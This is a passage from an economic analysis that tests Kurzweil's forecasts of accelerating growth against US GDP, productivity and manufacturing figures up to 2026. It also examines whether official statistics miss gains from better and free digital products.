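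Productivity rose by about 41% in the twenty years to 2025, while Kling's projection implied a rise of about 630%. The growth rate roughly halved in the first decade, whereas under the projection it would have doubled.

Incomes fell short by a similar margin. Kling's $35,000 is close to personal income per person in 2005, which was $35,424 according to the State Library of Iowa's *Per Capita Personal Income for the U.S. and States* (2010). Quarterly figures in the BEA's *Personal income per capita* (2025) average about $72,500 for 2024. Prices across the economy rose by about 54% between those years, so 2024 income was about $47,000 in 2005 prices.

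Kling worked out what followed from Kurzweil's view without fully endorsing it. He said he was sceptical about artificial intelligence and still uncomfortable with the government's growing commitments to future pensioners and patients. But he thought the productivity figures of the previous decade were "reasonably consistent" with the fast path. He opened with an anecdote about the economist Simon Kuznets, who taught that economists in 1850 and around 1900 had wrongly declared that such rapid progress couldn't continue. The anecdote is a good reason to doubt predictions that growth will stop, but it doesn't show that the growth rate will rise.

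When Kling discussed his essay on Econlib (2005), one reader, Barkley Rosser, questioned the step from innovation to productivity. If each additional unit of research yields less than the one before, innovation can double without productivity growth doubling. Another reader, Bernard Yomtov, said his computer was many times more powerful than the one he had owned five years earlier but hadn't made him many times more productive. Computers kept improving quickly after 2005 while productivity growth slowed, which fits this objection.

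Stefan Karlsson pointed out that slower growth in hours worked had more than cancelled the productivity gains. GDP had grown by only about 2.5% a year over the previous five years, as the BEA index confirms. Productivity and GDP can therefore follow different trends, and in 2005 only productivity, of the two, offered support for acceleration.

Another reader asked whether a forecast that productivity will keep growing by 1.6% a year is linear or exponential. It is exponential, although Kling, following Kurzweil, treats such forecasts as "intuitive linear" thinking. The disagreement between Kurzweil and conventional economists was over whether the growth rate would rise.

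### The record since 2002

In its 2026 review, FAI tested Kurzweil's 2001 forecast that annual growth could soon exceed 3.5%. It plotted quarterly growth from 2002 to 2024 and found no lasting increase. Full-year growth exceeded 3.5% only in 2004, early in the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. The BEA index gives 3.8% and 6.2% for those years, and 3.48% for 2005. Kurzweil had written only that the economy was capable of such growth, so a single slow year would be weak evidence against him, but the fact that growth exceeded 3.5% in only two of the 24 years from 2002 to 2025 is substantial evidence.

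FAI also reports no known growth forecasts by Kurzweil after *The Singularity Is Near*, which only relayed the World Bank's forecasts for the world economy. Rapid catch-up growth in China and India had raised those forecasts, and catching up with existing technology isn't evidence that technology is advancing faster. FAI says that Kurzweil left the paragraph containing the 3.5% figure out of later reprints of the essay, but the copy on a website of his collected writings, dated January 2025, includes it.

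FAI overstates income growth. It gives real GDP per person as about $44,000 in 2005, "in 2009 dollars", and about $70,000 today, which would be a rise of 59%. But the two amounts appear to be in different prices. The BEA's *Gross domestic product per capita* (2026) gives $44,052 for 2005, in 2005 prices. The $70,000 seems to come from *Real gross domestic product per capita* (2024), a series in 2017 prices that stood at $67,513 at the end of 2023. In 2017 prices, the 2005 amount would be about $54,000, so the true rise was about 30%. The World Bank's series gives 27% up to 2024.

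The correction strengthens FAI's case. In 2005 Kling asked whether the economy would grow faster than the cost of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. He wrote that it would have done so if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level. It was about 1.3 times that level. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil acknowledges that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s, and argues that much of the gap arises because GDP leaves out the value of free digital products.

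### The latest figures

GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of November 25, which Axios reported. Investment in AI and consumer spending both contributed to the upward revision. The 4.3% rate is above Kurzweil's 3.5%, and some people in the AI industry expect much faster growth. FAI quotes Elon Musk's forecast of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, and a guess by an OpenAI employee known as Roon that growth would exceed 5% in 2027.

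The 4.3% figure is an annualised rate, which is how much output would grow if it kept up the same pace for a year. Output rose by just under 1.1% during the quarter, compared with the 0.5% expected at a trend rate of 2% a year. The difference is about 0.6% of a quarter's output, and a shift in the timing of investment, trade or stockbuilding can easily be that large.

This is why annualised rates vary widely. FAI noted in January 2026 that most quarters under the Trump administration had been above 3.5%. Advisor Perspectives' *GDP Per Capita* (2026) then reported 0.48% for the last quarter of 2025 and 2.09% for the first quarter of 2026. Growth for 2025 as a whole was 2.1%. Full-year GDP growth exceeded 4.3% in 22 of the 76 years from 1950 to 2025, but only four of those years came after 1990.

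Productivity, which is more relevant to Kurzweil's argument, shows no sign of a break either. TrendForce's *United States*, a data page that republishes official figures, shows that output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, down from 2.9% in the first quarter. The 2.1% rate is close to the 2.0% average since 1987.

To estimate how fast growth would have to be to stand out, FAI fitted a simple textbook model to quarterly growth from late 2020 to 2025 and calculated the range that should contain 99% of results through 2027 if nothing fundamental changed. The range includes a quarter at 5% but ends well below 10%. Its limits are uncertain because the model uses only about twenty quarters, including the rebound from the pandemic, but 4.3% is clearly compatible with the old trend.

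Growth averaged over several years is a better test than growth in a single year. From 2001 to 2025, yearly growth averaged 2.1%, with a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the average) of 1.7 percentage points. A full year at 4.3% would be only 1.3 standard deviations above that average. If growth varied independently from year to year, a five-year average of 4.3% would be nearly three standard deviations above the old trend and hard to attribute to chance.

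In 2005, Kling asked how anyone would know that the economy was on the path to much higher growth before that growth had almost arrived. If the growth rate doubled every decade from 3.5%, a few years of data would be enough, because growth would be close to 5% after five years and 7% after ten. The US economy has not followed that path. An acceleration that began later, or from a much smaller base, would be harder to detect in advance from GDP alone. In *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) looked for earlier signs with a wider set of tests and concluded that the Singularity was not near.

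## Manufacturing output per hour

Output per hour in American factories grew by roughly 3.5% a year from 1987 to 2007, as Lashkari and Pearce (2026) calculate in *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*. It grew much faster than GDP per person, and its growth rate rose over the period. Of the economic series in *The Singularity Is Near*, this one came closest to acceleration in the strict sense, but output per hour stopped growing around 2010.

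### What the chart measures

Kurzweil's chart on page 101 uses a US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) series that starts in 1949. The chart's label gives the unit as constant 1996 dollars, but BLS published the series as an index that equals 100 in 1996. The index measures output per hour relative to 1996, not in dollars, so a value of 50 means that an hour's work produced half as much as in 1996.

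BLS calculates output per hour by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The hours include those of owners and unpaid family members as well as employees. Real output depends on a price index. Suppose factory sales rise by 10%, measured prices rise by 4% and hours fall by 2%. Real output then rises by 5.8% (1.10 / 1.04), and output per hour by 7.9% (1.058 / 0.98). If the true price rise was only 2%, the productivity figure is about two points too low.

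In a talk, Kurzweil (2006) described the trend as exponential growth in "the value of a human hour of labor", from $30 to $130 in 45 years. The yearly rate follows from the two amounts:

ln(130 / 30) / 45 = 0.0326

Output per hour grows by 3.3% a year in this series, doubling every 21 years. The amounts may be index values with a dollar sign added, since an index that stood at 100 in 1996 and grew by 4% a year would have reached 130 around 2003. The growth rate would be the same either way. "The value of an hour of labour" is a misleading name for output per hour, which also rises when workers get better machines or make a better-designed product.

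Two endpoints give only an average rate, so they can't show whether growth was speeding up, as Kurzweil believed it was. In the 2001 essay, he reported that manufacturing productivity had grown by 4.4% a year from 1995 to 1999, and by 6.5% a year in durable goods such as machinery, cars and computers. He took these figures to mark the start of a steep phase. Output per hour doubles in 16 years at 4.4% a year, and in 11 years at 6.5%.

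Later data supported him for a while. The next table gives average growth over each business cycle, from BLS figures published in March 2026, with the last row updated from the December release.

| Business cycle | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1987–1990 | 2.2% |
| 1990–2001 | 3.7% |
| 2001–2007 | 4.7% |
| 2007–2019 | 0.1% |
| 2019–third quarter of 2026 | 0.3% |

The growth rate more than doubled in the roughly fifteen years between the middle of the first cycle and the middle of the third. Anyone who extended that pattern in 2007 would have expected growth of nearly 10% a year by about 2020.

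### The record after 2005

To test the steady 3.3% trend, the table below compares the BLS index with two projections starting in the first quarter of 2007, shortly after Kurzweil's talk. One projection grows at 3.3% a year and the other at 4.4%, the rate of the late 1990s. The value for 2026 is estimated from the growth rate since 2019.

| Quarter | Actual index | At 3.3% a year | At 4.4% a year |
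|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, first | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2011, first | 110.7 | 114 | 119 |
| 2015, first | 108.0 | 130 | 141 |
| 2019, fourth | 104.1 | 151 | 173 |
| 2022, fourth | 103.1 | 167 | 197 |
| 2025, third | 106.6 | 182 | 222 |
| 2026, third | about 106 | 188 | 232 |

The index stayed fairly close to the 3.3% path until early 2011, even through a severe recession. It then fell for most of the next decade, and in late 2026 it was still about 4% below its 2011 peak. Starting the test in 2005 makes little difference. Calculated backwards from BLS growth rates, the index was roughly 93 that year, so output per hour has risen by about 14% in 21 years, whereas growth of 3.3% a year would have nearly doubled it.

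BLS changed its classification of industries in 2004, and the new series is not directly comparable with figures published before the change, according to *Manufacturing Sector*, a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database. The test therefore applies Kurzweil's growth rate to a new series. The change of series can't explain the break in 2010, because the new series grew at the same rate as the old one until then. Gordon and Ryu (2026), in *Does the Import Invasion Explain the Mysterious Disappearance of Productivity Growth*, put growth at 3.3% a year from 1987 to 2010 and −0.3% a year from 2010 to 2023.

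Manufacturing output per hour has grown little since 2007, and it grew only because hours worked fell more than output did. In the third quarter of 2025, factories produced 4% less than in early 2007, with 10% fewer hours.

A recovery seemed to begin in 2025, when output per hour rose at annual rates of 3.5%, 2.9% and 3.7% in the first three quarters. It fell 0.9% in the fourth, according to FRED. The index then rose again and stood at 100.2 in the second quarter of 2026 (2017 average = 100). Productivity rose in only 39 of 80 manufacturing industries in 2025, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026).

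The latest figures are no better. On 5 November 2026, Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported preliminary manufacturing productivity growth of 0.3% at an annual rate. On 8 December, BLS revised this to −0.5%, which left output per hour 0.1% lower than a year earlier. In the same release, BLS raised its estimate for the wider nonfarm business sector from 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest rate since 2020, but that growth did not come from manufacturing.

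### How one industry shaped the trend

Much of the growth before 2007 came from computers and electronics. In *Measuring Manufacturing*, Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon (2015) calculated growth without this industry, using real value added, which is an industry's output minus the inputs it buys from others. From 1997 to 2007, real value added grew by 22% a year in computers and electronics and by less than 5% a year in petroleum and coal products, the next fastest industry. Seven industries shrank.

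Computers and electronics accounted for only 10 to 13% of manufacturing value added, but without them the sector's growth falls from 3.6% a year to 1.2%. This is because an industry with a 12% weight growing at 22% a year contributes about 2.6 percentage points, while the other 88%, growing at 1.2%, contributes about 1.1. Growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour, capital and other inputs don't explain, also falls by almost half without computers and electronics.

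Sales of computers and semiconductors were fairly flat in dollar terms from 2002 until the 2008 recession. Their measured output rose sharply because statisticians adjust prices for quality, not because American factories shipped 22% more computers every year. If this year's processor costs the same as last year's but does more, the price index falls, and the same sales count as more output.

The BLS price index for microprocessors fell by 52% a year between 1997 and 2011. Output is measured as sales divided by the price index, so a chip maker with constant sales and hours would more than double its measured output per hour each year (1/0.48 ≈ 2.08). Over the 14 years, a dollar's worth of processors came to count as nearly 30,000 times as much output as at the start. The indices for portable and desktop computers fell more slowly, by 36% and 28% a year.

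These gains are mostly real. The economics blog Noahpinion points out in *Why has U.S. manufacturing productivity stagnated for over a decade?* that making better products is real productivity growth. Susan Houseman says in the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview Susan Houseman on Measuring Manufacturing Productivity* that known statistical biases account for only a small part of the computer industry's growth, because its actual productivity growth is so high.

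The price adjustment weakens the chart as separate evidence for Kurzweil's law. He had already plotted the rising number of calculations that $1,000 could buy. The same improvement enters the manufacturing series through the price index, so the two charts partly show the same trend. To show that faster computing was speeding up the rest of the economy, he needed evidence of productivity gains in industries that use computers, not only in the one that makes them.

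Dorn, Acemoglu and Autor looked for productivity gains in manufacturing industries that invest heavily in information technology. They found limited evidence of faster productivity growth, and none since the late 1990s. Where productivity rose, output fell, and employment fell faster. Kurzweil's account implies nearly the opposite, since cheaper and better tools should have helped these industries expand.

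Kurzweil also forecast in the 2006 talk that information technology, "narrowly defined", would make up most of the economy by 2020. If a fast-growing industry makes up a growing share of the economy, average growth should rise towards that industry's rate. In manufacturing, the computer and electronics industry's output grew vastly by the official measure, but falling prices kept its share of the sector's value added in money terms between 10 and 13% from 1997 to 2007.

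### Why output per hour stopped growing

Economists disagree about how far the computer industry also explains the stagnation. Atalay, Hortacsu and colleagues (*Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, 2026) attribute nearly all of the growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity since 1987, and its later decline, to a few computer-related industries. Lashkari and Pearce find a much broader slowdown. They attribute about 70% of the slowdown in output per hour to manufacturing outside the four industries with the fastest productivity growth before 2007, which include computers and electronics.

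The two findings are compatible because they concern different measures. Growth in output per hour fell by about four percentage points, while growth in total factor productivity fell by only 1.1 to 1.4. Most of the difference must come from slower growth in the machinery, materials and other inputs used per hour of work. Computers can therefore account for most of the slowdown in total factor productivity without explaining most of the slowdown in output per hour, which is the one relevant to Kurzweil's chart. Conor Gowder, writing for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, found that only 5 of 21 manufacturing industries had higher output per hour in 2022 than in 2012, and that computers and electronics was not among the five.

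Gordon and Ryu trace the problem to 2000, when manufacturing output stopped growing. In their account, competition from imports closed American plants and squeezed profits. The surviving factories had spare capacity, so firms invested less in equipment and research, and innovation suffered.

The main difficulty for the import explanation is the ten-year gap before productivity stalled. Noahpinion offers two reasons why the damage could have stayed hidden. Chinese competition drove out the least productive firms first, which raises the average even if no surviving factory improves. Official statistics also tend to miss the saving when a manufacturer switches to a cheaper foreign supplier, so they include output that American factories didn't produce. Houseman and colleagues report an earlier estimate that the shift to imported parts led statisticians to overstate growth in manufacturing's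 real value added by up to 20% between 1997 and 2007. Both effects would fade once offshoring slowed, as it did after the 2008–2009 recession. They make the import explanation fit the timing better, though it still depends on a long chain of causes.

Too little investment could explain the slowdown in output per hour. Capital per worker has grown more slowly since 2009, and the productivity of workers with less new equipment should also grow more slowly. This is consistent with the large gap between the two productivity slowdowns. But more recent data suggest that more investment may not be enough. Poleg's *Manufacturing Became More Capital-Intensive Without a Productivity Breakout* found that capital per hour rose between 2019 and 2024, while output per hour did not pass its 2019 level. New factories can take years to reach full production, so five years may be too short a test.

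One possible explanation for the slowdown is that leading firms kept improving while others failed to copy them. Lashkari and Pearce tested this with data on publicly traded companies, defining leaders as the top 10% of firms in each industry. When they ranked firms by employment or revenue, leaders and followers slowed together. When they ranked firms by productivity, leaders kept growing, and followers accounted for 88% of the slowdown in output per hour. However, these highly productive firms are mostly small, and which firms are at the top changes often. The gap between leaders and followers also doesn't explain why the largest manufacturers stalled.

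**Research that yields less.** Companies did not stop trying to innovate. Lashkari and Pearce found that spending on research and development (R&D), relative to output or employment, was higher in 2022 than in 1987 among leaders and followers alike. They then estimated how strongly R&D in one four-year period affects productivity in the next:

log(next productivity) = α · log(R&D) + φ · log(current productivity) + a fixed term for each firm or industry

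α is the percentage by which productivity rises when R&D rises by 1%, and φ allows for the tendency of productive firms to stay productive. At the industry level, α was a third to a half lower for 1987–2022 than for 1987–2006. In one of the firm-level estimates, it fell from 0.103 to 0.066, so a 10% increase in R&D would raise later productivity by about 0.6% instead of 1%.

Under the law of accelerating returns, Kurzweil expects growing resources to add a second level of exponential growth, but in this evidence resources grew and the return on them fell. The evidence is weaker for individual firms than for industries, since the firm-level decline is smaller once the model allows for shocks common to all firms in a period. The method also can't distinguish harder problems from a shift towards research whose benefits the statistics miss. Lashkari and Pearce cite a 2025 study by Ando, Bessen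 and Wang that found ideas were not getting harder to find.

**Exhausted technologies.** A more pessimistic possibility is that factories have already made the big gains from electricity, combustion engines and computer control. Noahpinion notes that total factor productivity has been flat across several advanced economies since about 2010, but those figures cover entire economies. Manufacturing productivity kept rising in Germany, South Korea and France, perhaps because they were catching up with the United States. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, asks in *Don’t Worry About Manufacturing Jobs. Worry About Manufacturing Productivity* (2024) why technological stagnation would affect only factories. Productivity rose by 28% in the nonfarm business sector between 2008 and 2024, compared with 1% in manufacturing. That is a good argument against a general halt in technology, but the technologies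 specific to factories may still have run out.

**Missed improvements in quality.** Part of the stagnation may be a measurement error. BLS puts less effort into adjusting producer and import price indices for quality than it does for consumer price indices, so Atalay and colleagues compared the two groups. Where consumer prices fell faster, they treated the gap as quality improvement that the productivity figures had missed. They estimate that the official figures understate yearly growth in total factor productivity by 1.4 percentage points in durable manufacturing and 0.3 in nondurable. An earlier version of their paper, summarised in BFI's *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (2025), put the error for all manufacturing at about 0.8 points.

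A correction of 0.8 points would turn Gordon and Ryu's decline of 0.3% a year into growth of 0.5%, still far below 3.3%. It would also raise growth in some of the years before 2010. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *How Has U.S. Manufacturing Been Going Over the Past Generation?*, also regards the slowdown as real but the absolute stagnation as probably a result of mismeasurement.

No single explanation accounts for the whole slowdown. Import competition and weak investment best fit the broad slowdown in output per hour, while weaker returns to research and the end of the computer boom better explain the slowdown in total factor productivity. All of these explanations could hold even if some technologies kept improving.

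### What one sector can show

The series covers goods made in factories in the United States, wherever the technology comes from. Houseman and colleagues report that the share of the world's personal computers assembled in the United States fell from about 12% to 5% between 2001 and 2012. Many American firms that design advanced chips pay foundries in Taiwan or Singapore to make them. If such a firm designs a chip that is twice as fast, computing improves around the world, but output per hour in American chip factories stays the same. The series can therefore stagnate while the technology Kurzweil cared about most advances rapidly.

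Manufacturing's influence on the American economy is also shrinking. BFI notes that manufacturing employment has fallen by more than a quarter since 1997, while private employment outside farming has grown by more than a quarter, so manufacturing's share of those jobs has fallen by over 40%. The FRED Blog's *Manufacturing employment and productivity* adds that manufacturing's share of employment began to decline long before the surge of Chinese imports in the early 2000s.

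A sector that employs 20% of workers and raises its productivity by 3.3% a year adds roughly 0.7 percentage points to productivity growth in the whole economy. If its share of workers halves, the same growth adds only about 0.3 points. Fast productivity growth can itself cause such a decline, because a sector needs fewer workers when output per hour rises faster than demand for its products. Even if manufacturing productivity had continued along Kurzweil's trend line, its growth would have had less and less effect on average incomes.

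Since 2007, productivity has grown faster in the rest of the economy than in manufacturing. According to BLS, output per hour in the nonfarm business sector grew by 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and by 2.3% a year from 2019 to the third quarter of 2026. BLS measures output differently for the two sectors and advises against comparing them directly, but the gap is probably too large for the difference in method to explain. Judging technology by manufacturing alone would have given too optimistic a view of the economy in 2005 and too pessimistic a view in 2026.

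Still, the stagnation of manufacturing output per hour is a problem for Kurzweil's law. Manufacturing accounts for most private R&D spending in the United States, and its firms can adopt new technology by buying better machines. If better tools reliably led to faster progress, that progress should have appeared in factories among the first places.

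## Whether the statistics miss technological progress

Kurzweil's main reply to slow measured growth is that official figures leave out much of what technology provides. In the 2001 essay, he argued that statisticians give too little credit for better products. In his 2024 book, he added that people get many digital products free, so GDP hardly reflects them. Economists agree that the figures miss real improvements. The important questions for Kurzweil's law are how much they miss and whether they miss more than they used to.

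### Better products and price indices

As in the factory figures, an error in measured inflation causes an opposite error in measured growth. Suppose a company sells a million phones at $500 one year and a million at $550 the next, and the new model is 20% better. If statisticians treat the two models as equivalent, they record 10% inflation and no growth in output. If they adjust for quality, a phone as good as last year's now costs $458 (550 / 1.2), so they record an 8% fall in prices and a 20% rise in output.

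BLS tracks the prices of particular items and looks for a replacement when one disappears from the shops. *Quantifying Quality Growth* (Bils and Klenow, 2000) reported how it handled replacements for 66 durable goods, such as cars, furniture and vacuum cleaners. In 46% of cases, BLS treated the new item as equivalent to the old one. In 22%, it put a value on the difference in quality. In the other 32%, it assumed that the item's price had changed as much as the prices of similar items.

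Kurzweil cited these two economists for the claim that the quality of existing goods had risen by 1.5% a year for 20 years. He said that the BLS allowed for only 0.5%, and concluded that official inflation was at least one percentage point too high, which would make measured growth too low by the same amount.

The estimates in the paper are different. Bils and Klenow started from the fact that richer households buy better versions of a product. In surveys from 1980 to 1996, a household that spent 1% more on non-durable goods paid about 1% more for a car, but no more than 0.25% more for a vacuum cleaner. As the whole country gets richer, the average car should therefore improve faster than the average vacuum cleaner. If BLS had fully adjusted for quality, its price index for cars would have had no reason to rise faster as well. Across the 66 goods, however, BLS prices did rise faster where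 Bils and Klenow expected faster improvement. They expressed the error as

measured inflation = true inflation + μ × quality growth

where μ is the share of quality growth that BLS mistakes for inflation. They put μ at about 0.6. By their estimate, quality rose by 3.7% a year. BLS allowed for about 1.5 points of this and counted the other 2.2 as inflation. The result depends on the assumption that true prices didn't rise faster for the goods on which richer households trade up the most.

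In this paper, 1.5% is roughly the improvement that BLS had already counted, and the improvement it missed is larger than Kurzweil claimed. But the 66 goods made up only 12.4% of the consumer price index, so this error would raise overall inflation by only about 0.3 points a year. Broader estimates come closer to his figure. In 1996 the Boskin Commission concluded that the index overstated inflation by 0.8 to 1.6 points a year, according to Money and Banking's *Are we overestimating inflation (again?)*. NBER's *Measuring the Growth from Better and Better Goods* attributes 0.6 points of the commission's estimate to missed improvements in quality.

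### Free products and consumer surplus

In passages FAI quotes from the 2024 book, Kurzweil writes that "several trillion dollars" seem to be missing from the economy. His example is the IBM 7094 computer he used as a student. MIT bought it in 1963 for $3.1 million (about $30 million in 2023 prices), and the full amount counted towards GDP. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP.

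The example shows how cheap computing has become, but not how much value the statistics miss. At the IBM machine's price per unit of power, a phone 100,000 times as powerful would be worth $3 trillion, more than a tenth of US GDP. Nobody would pay that because, as FAI points out, each further increase in computing power is worth less to its user than the one before. Real GDP already reflects part of the improvement, since statisticians adjust computer prices for quality.

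Kurzweil's argument about free products is better. It depends on consumer surplus, the difference between the most someone would pay for a product and what they actually pay. Suppose a driver would pay up to $50 a year for maps and buys a road atlas for $20. GDP includes the $20, and the driver's surplus is $30. If the driver then switches to a free app that is just as good, the surplus rises to $50, but GDP falls by $20.

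But GDP has never included consumer surplus, as Syverson (2016) points out in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*. GDP left out $30 of the atlas's value as well as the whole value of the app. To establish that growth has been faster than the figures suggest, Kurzweil would need to show how much the total surplus has grown and compare that with its growth in earlier periods.

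### Valuing time on social media

Kurzweil estimates the surplus from the time people spend. If someone could earn $20 by mowing a neighbour's lawn but spends the time on TikTok, he reasons, TikTok must be worth at least $20 to that person. Using a method that Tim Worstall had applied to Facebook in Forbes in 2015, he made the following calculation for 2020:

1. The United States had about 258 million adults, and 72% of them used social media, which gives 186 million users.
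2. They spent an average of 35 minutes a day on Facebook, or 39.6 billion hours over the year.
3. At the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, those hours were worth about $287 billion.

Kurzweil's estimate for all social media, based on average use of two hours and three minutes a day, is just over $1 trillion. Advertising on these services contributed only $36.1 billion to GDP.

The same method applies to television in the 1960s, which was also free to watch once a household had a set. In 1965 the United States had roughly 120 million adults, a minimum wage of $1.25 and a GDP of about $740 billion. If every adult watched for one hour a day, television would be worth $55 billion by this method, or 7.4% of GDP. The $1 trillion for social media was just under 5% of GDP in 2020, a share television would have matched at about 40 minutes of viewing a day.

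If Americans watched television for an hour and a half a day, it was worth 11% of GDP. Most American homes got their first set in the 1950s and early 1960s, so counting this value would add about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth between 1950 and 1965. Counting social media would add about 0.3 points a year between 2005 and 2020. Measured growth was already faster in the earlier period, so Kurzweil's method would make the later slowdown look worse.

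A more basic flaw is that the method values an hour the same however people spend it. If someone moves an hour a day from television to Facebook, Kurzweil's sum adds an hour's wages for Facebook but subtracts nothing for the television given up. Across all activities, the total can grow only if people have more free time or the wage rises. By Syverson's broad definition, Americans had 11.0 hours of leisure a day in 2004 and 10.8 in 2014. A calculation based on hours alone would therefore show no gain over that decade, even if every website and app had become far better.

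Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, compare free digital services with television and with playing soccer with one's children. In each case, people combine something they buy, such as a ball or an internet connection, with their own time to produce something they enjoy. National accounts include the purchase but not the enjoyment. This may make them a poor measure of well-being, but the omission long predates the internet.

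### When an error can explain a slowdown

Measured growth equals true growth minus the growth that statisticians miss. If they miss the same amount every year, measured growth is always too low, but it rises and falls by the same amount as true growth. Kurzweil's essay gives productivity growth rates of 1.6% until 1994 and 2.4% afterwards. Adding the one percentage point he says is missing raises them to 2.6% and 3.4%, but the increase is still 0.8 points. Mismeasurement can therefore explain a slowdown only if statisticians began to miss more growth than before.

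In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil calls the productivity statistics "greatly understated", then two paragraphs later uses them as evidence that productivity gains are reaching the steep part of an exponential curve. Both claims can be true if the error was steady, but then the later slowdown is as real as the speed-up of the 1990s. If the error varied a lot between periods, the statistics are weak evidence for both the speed-up and the slowdown. To accept the speed-up and dismiss the slowdown, Kurzweil needs evidence that the error grew after about 2004.

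Measurement errors were already large in the years of fast growth. Broda and Weinstein estimated that the consumer price index overstated inflation in the goods they studied by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points a year between 1994 and 2003 because of new and better goods. According to Money and Banking, experts thought by the mid-2000s that BLS reforms had reduced the index's total error by as much as half a point. If the error did shrink, true growth slowed by more than the official figures show. But the error may have grown again because of information technology, health care and digital content, according to Money and Banking.

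Other corrections would weaken the evidence for the earlier speed-up. *Variety, the spice of life, has measurable value* reports an estimate that the standard index overstated import prices by about 1.2% a year because it ignored the growing choice of products. The greatest gains from variety came between 1972 and 1988, when measured living standards were relatively stagnant, so counting them would make the 1990s stand out less.

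### Looking for the missing output

Syverson worked out how large the error would have to be. In the nonfarm business sector, productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in 1995–2004 to 1.3% from 2005 to the third quarter of 2015. For the whole economy, he estimated a drop of 0.324 percentage points per quarter. Over 43 quarters, this compounds to

1.00324^43 ≈ 1.15

Without the slowdown, GDP in 2015 would have been about 15% higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 per person. If measurement error explains the whole slowdown, the average American must have been receiving $8,400 a year in unmeasured benefits that didn't exist in 2004.

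Syverson compared the missing $2.7 trillion with published estimates of the consumer surplus from internet access, which should include much of the value of free online services. Updated to 2015, the estimates based on what households pay for broadband ranged from $17 billion to $132 billion, at most 5% of the missing amount. A method that Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow developed in 2006, which accounts for the time people spend online, gave a much larger estimate. Syverson valued every hour of leisure at the average after-tax wage of $21.90, about three times the minimum wage that Kurzweil used, and got a gain of $842 billion since 2004, less than a third of the missing amount.

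Syverson also checked whether the slowdown was larger in countries that use or produce more digital technology. Annual productivity growth fell in 29 of the 30 countries with suitable data, by an average of 1.2 percentage points. The size of the fall was unrelated to the share of households with broadband, and had no statistically significant relationship with the technology industries' share of the economy. The test can miss a modest effect, because its margin of error allows a typical difference in broadband access between countries to change the slowdown by about 0.3 percentage points. But if measurement error explained most of the slowdown, some relationship with digital technology should have been visible.

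The technology industries themselves are probably too small to account for the $2.7 trillion of missing output. Syverson grouped computer and electronics manufacturing, the information sector and computer services, which together made up 7.7% of GDP in 2004. Their measured real output rose 64% by 2015. To account for all the missing output, it would have had to reach nearly five times its 2004 level, and output per worker would have had to rise 363%.

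National income has exceeded GDP since 2004, although the two should in principle be equal, and this may be another sign of missing output. The gap could arise if companies pay people to make products and then give those products away. But it opened in 1998, when productivity was growing fast, and it coincided with high profits and a falling share of income for workers. Syverson doesn't treat any single test as decisive, but he concludes from all of his tests together that much of the slowdown, and perhaps most of it, is probably real.

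Byrne and colleagues asked whether the measurement errors had grown. They corrected the figures for business-sector productivity, whose annual growth was about 1.75 percentage points lower after 2004. Official prices missed somewhat more of the improvement in computers and communications equipment after 2004 than before, but American factories were making much less of this equipment by then, so the error had less effect on US output. Corrections for better internet access, online shopping, globalisation and fracking narrowed the slowdown by about 0.2 points, but corrections for technology and other investment widened it by slightly more.

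Productivity growth also slowed in industries whose output is relatively easy to measure, such as retail, wholesale and manufacturing outside information technology. If growing measurement errors were the main cause, the slowdown should have been concentrated in industries whose output is hard to measure.

Byrne and colleagues considered free digital services separately. An estimate based on time spent online put the gains at the equivalent of 0.3 points of growth a year, about a sixth of the slowdown. The researchers would leave these gains out of productivity because households produce them in their own time. Valuing the services by the advertising that pays for them adds less than 0.01 points a year to growth after 2004, and at least as much before.

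More recent work on factory prices by Atalay and colleagues reaches a similar conclusion. Their correction raises total factor productivity growth in manufacturing by an average of 0.65 points a year from 1997 to 2023, but they also found that official figures overstated growth elsewhere by 0.25 points. The errors partly offset each other because one industry's output is another's input. If computers improve faster than official prices suggest, computer makers are more productive than they seem, but the offices that buy the computers use more equipment than the figures show. The errors were slightly larger before 2009 than after, so they can't explain why growth slowed.

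### Experiments that value free goods

Researchers can ask people to choose between a service and money instead of using wages to value people's time. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023; final article 2025) used choice experiments that gave participants a reason to answer truthfully, and proposed a measure, also called GDP-B, that adds the benefits of new and free goods to the conventional accounts. Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and improvements in smartphones added about 0.63.

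These figures are the strongest support for Kurzweil's defence. Together they add up to about 0.7 percentage points a year, nearly half of the 1.5-point slowdown that Syverson studied. Most of the gain comes from a device people pay for, so the experiments support Kurzweil's point about powerful, cheap hardware more than his point about free social media.

But the 0.7 points would reduce the slowdown only if statisticians had missed less in earlier years, and Broda and Weinstein's estimate of 0.6 to 0.9 points for 1994–2003 suggests they hadn't. The two figures are similar in size, but subtracting one from the other would be misleading because Broda and Weinstein estimate errors in consumer prices, while GDP-B measures welfare. Byrne and colleagues also note that BLS added video recorders and mobile phones to the consumer price index about a decade after they appeared, when their prices had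 already fallen by around 80%.

### The best answer for an advocate

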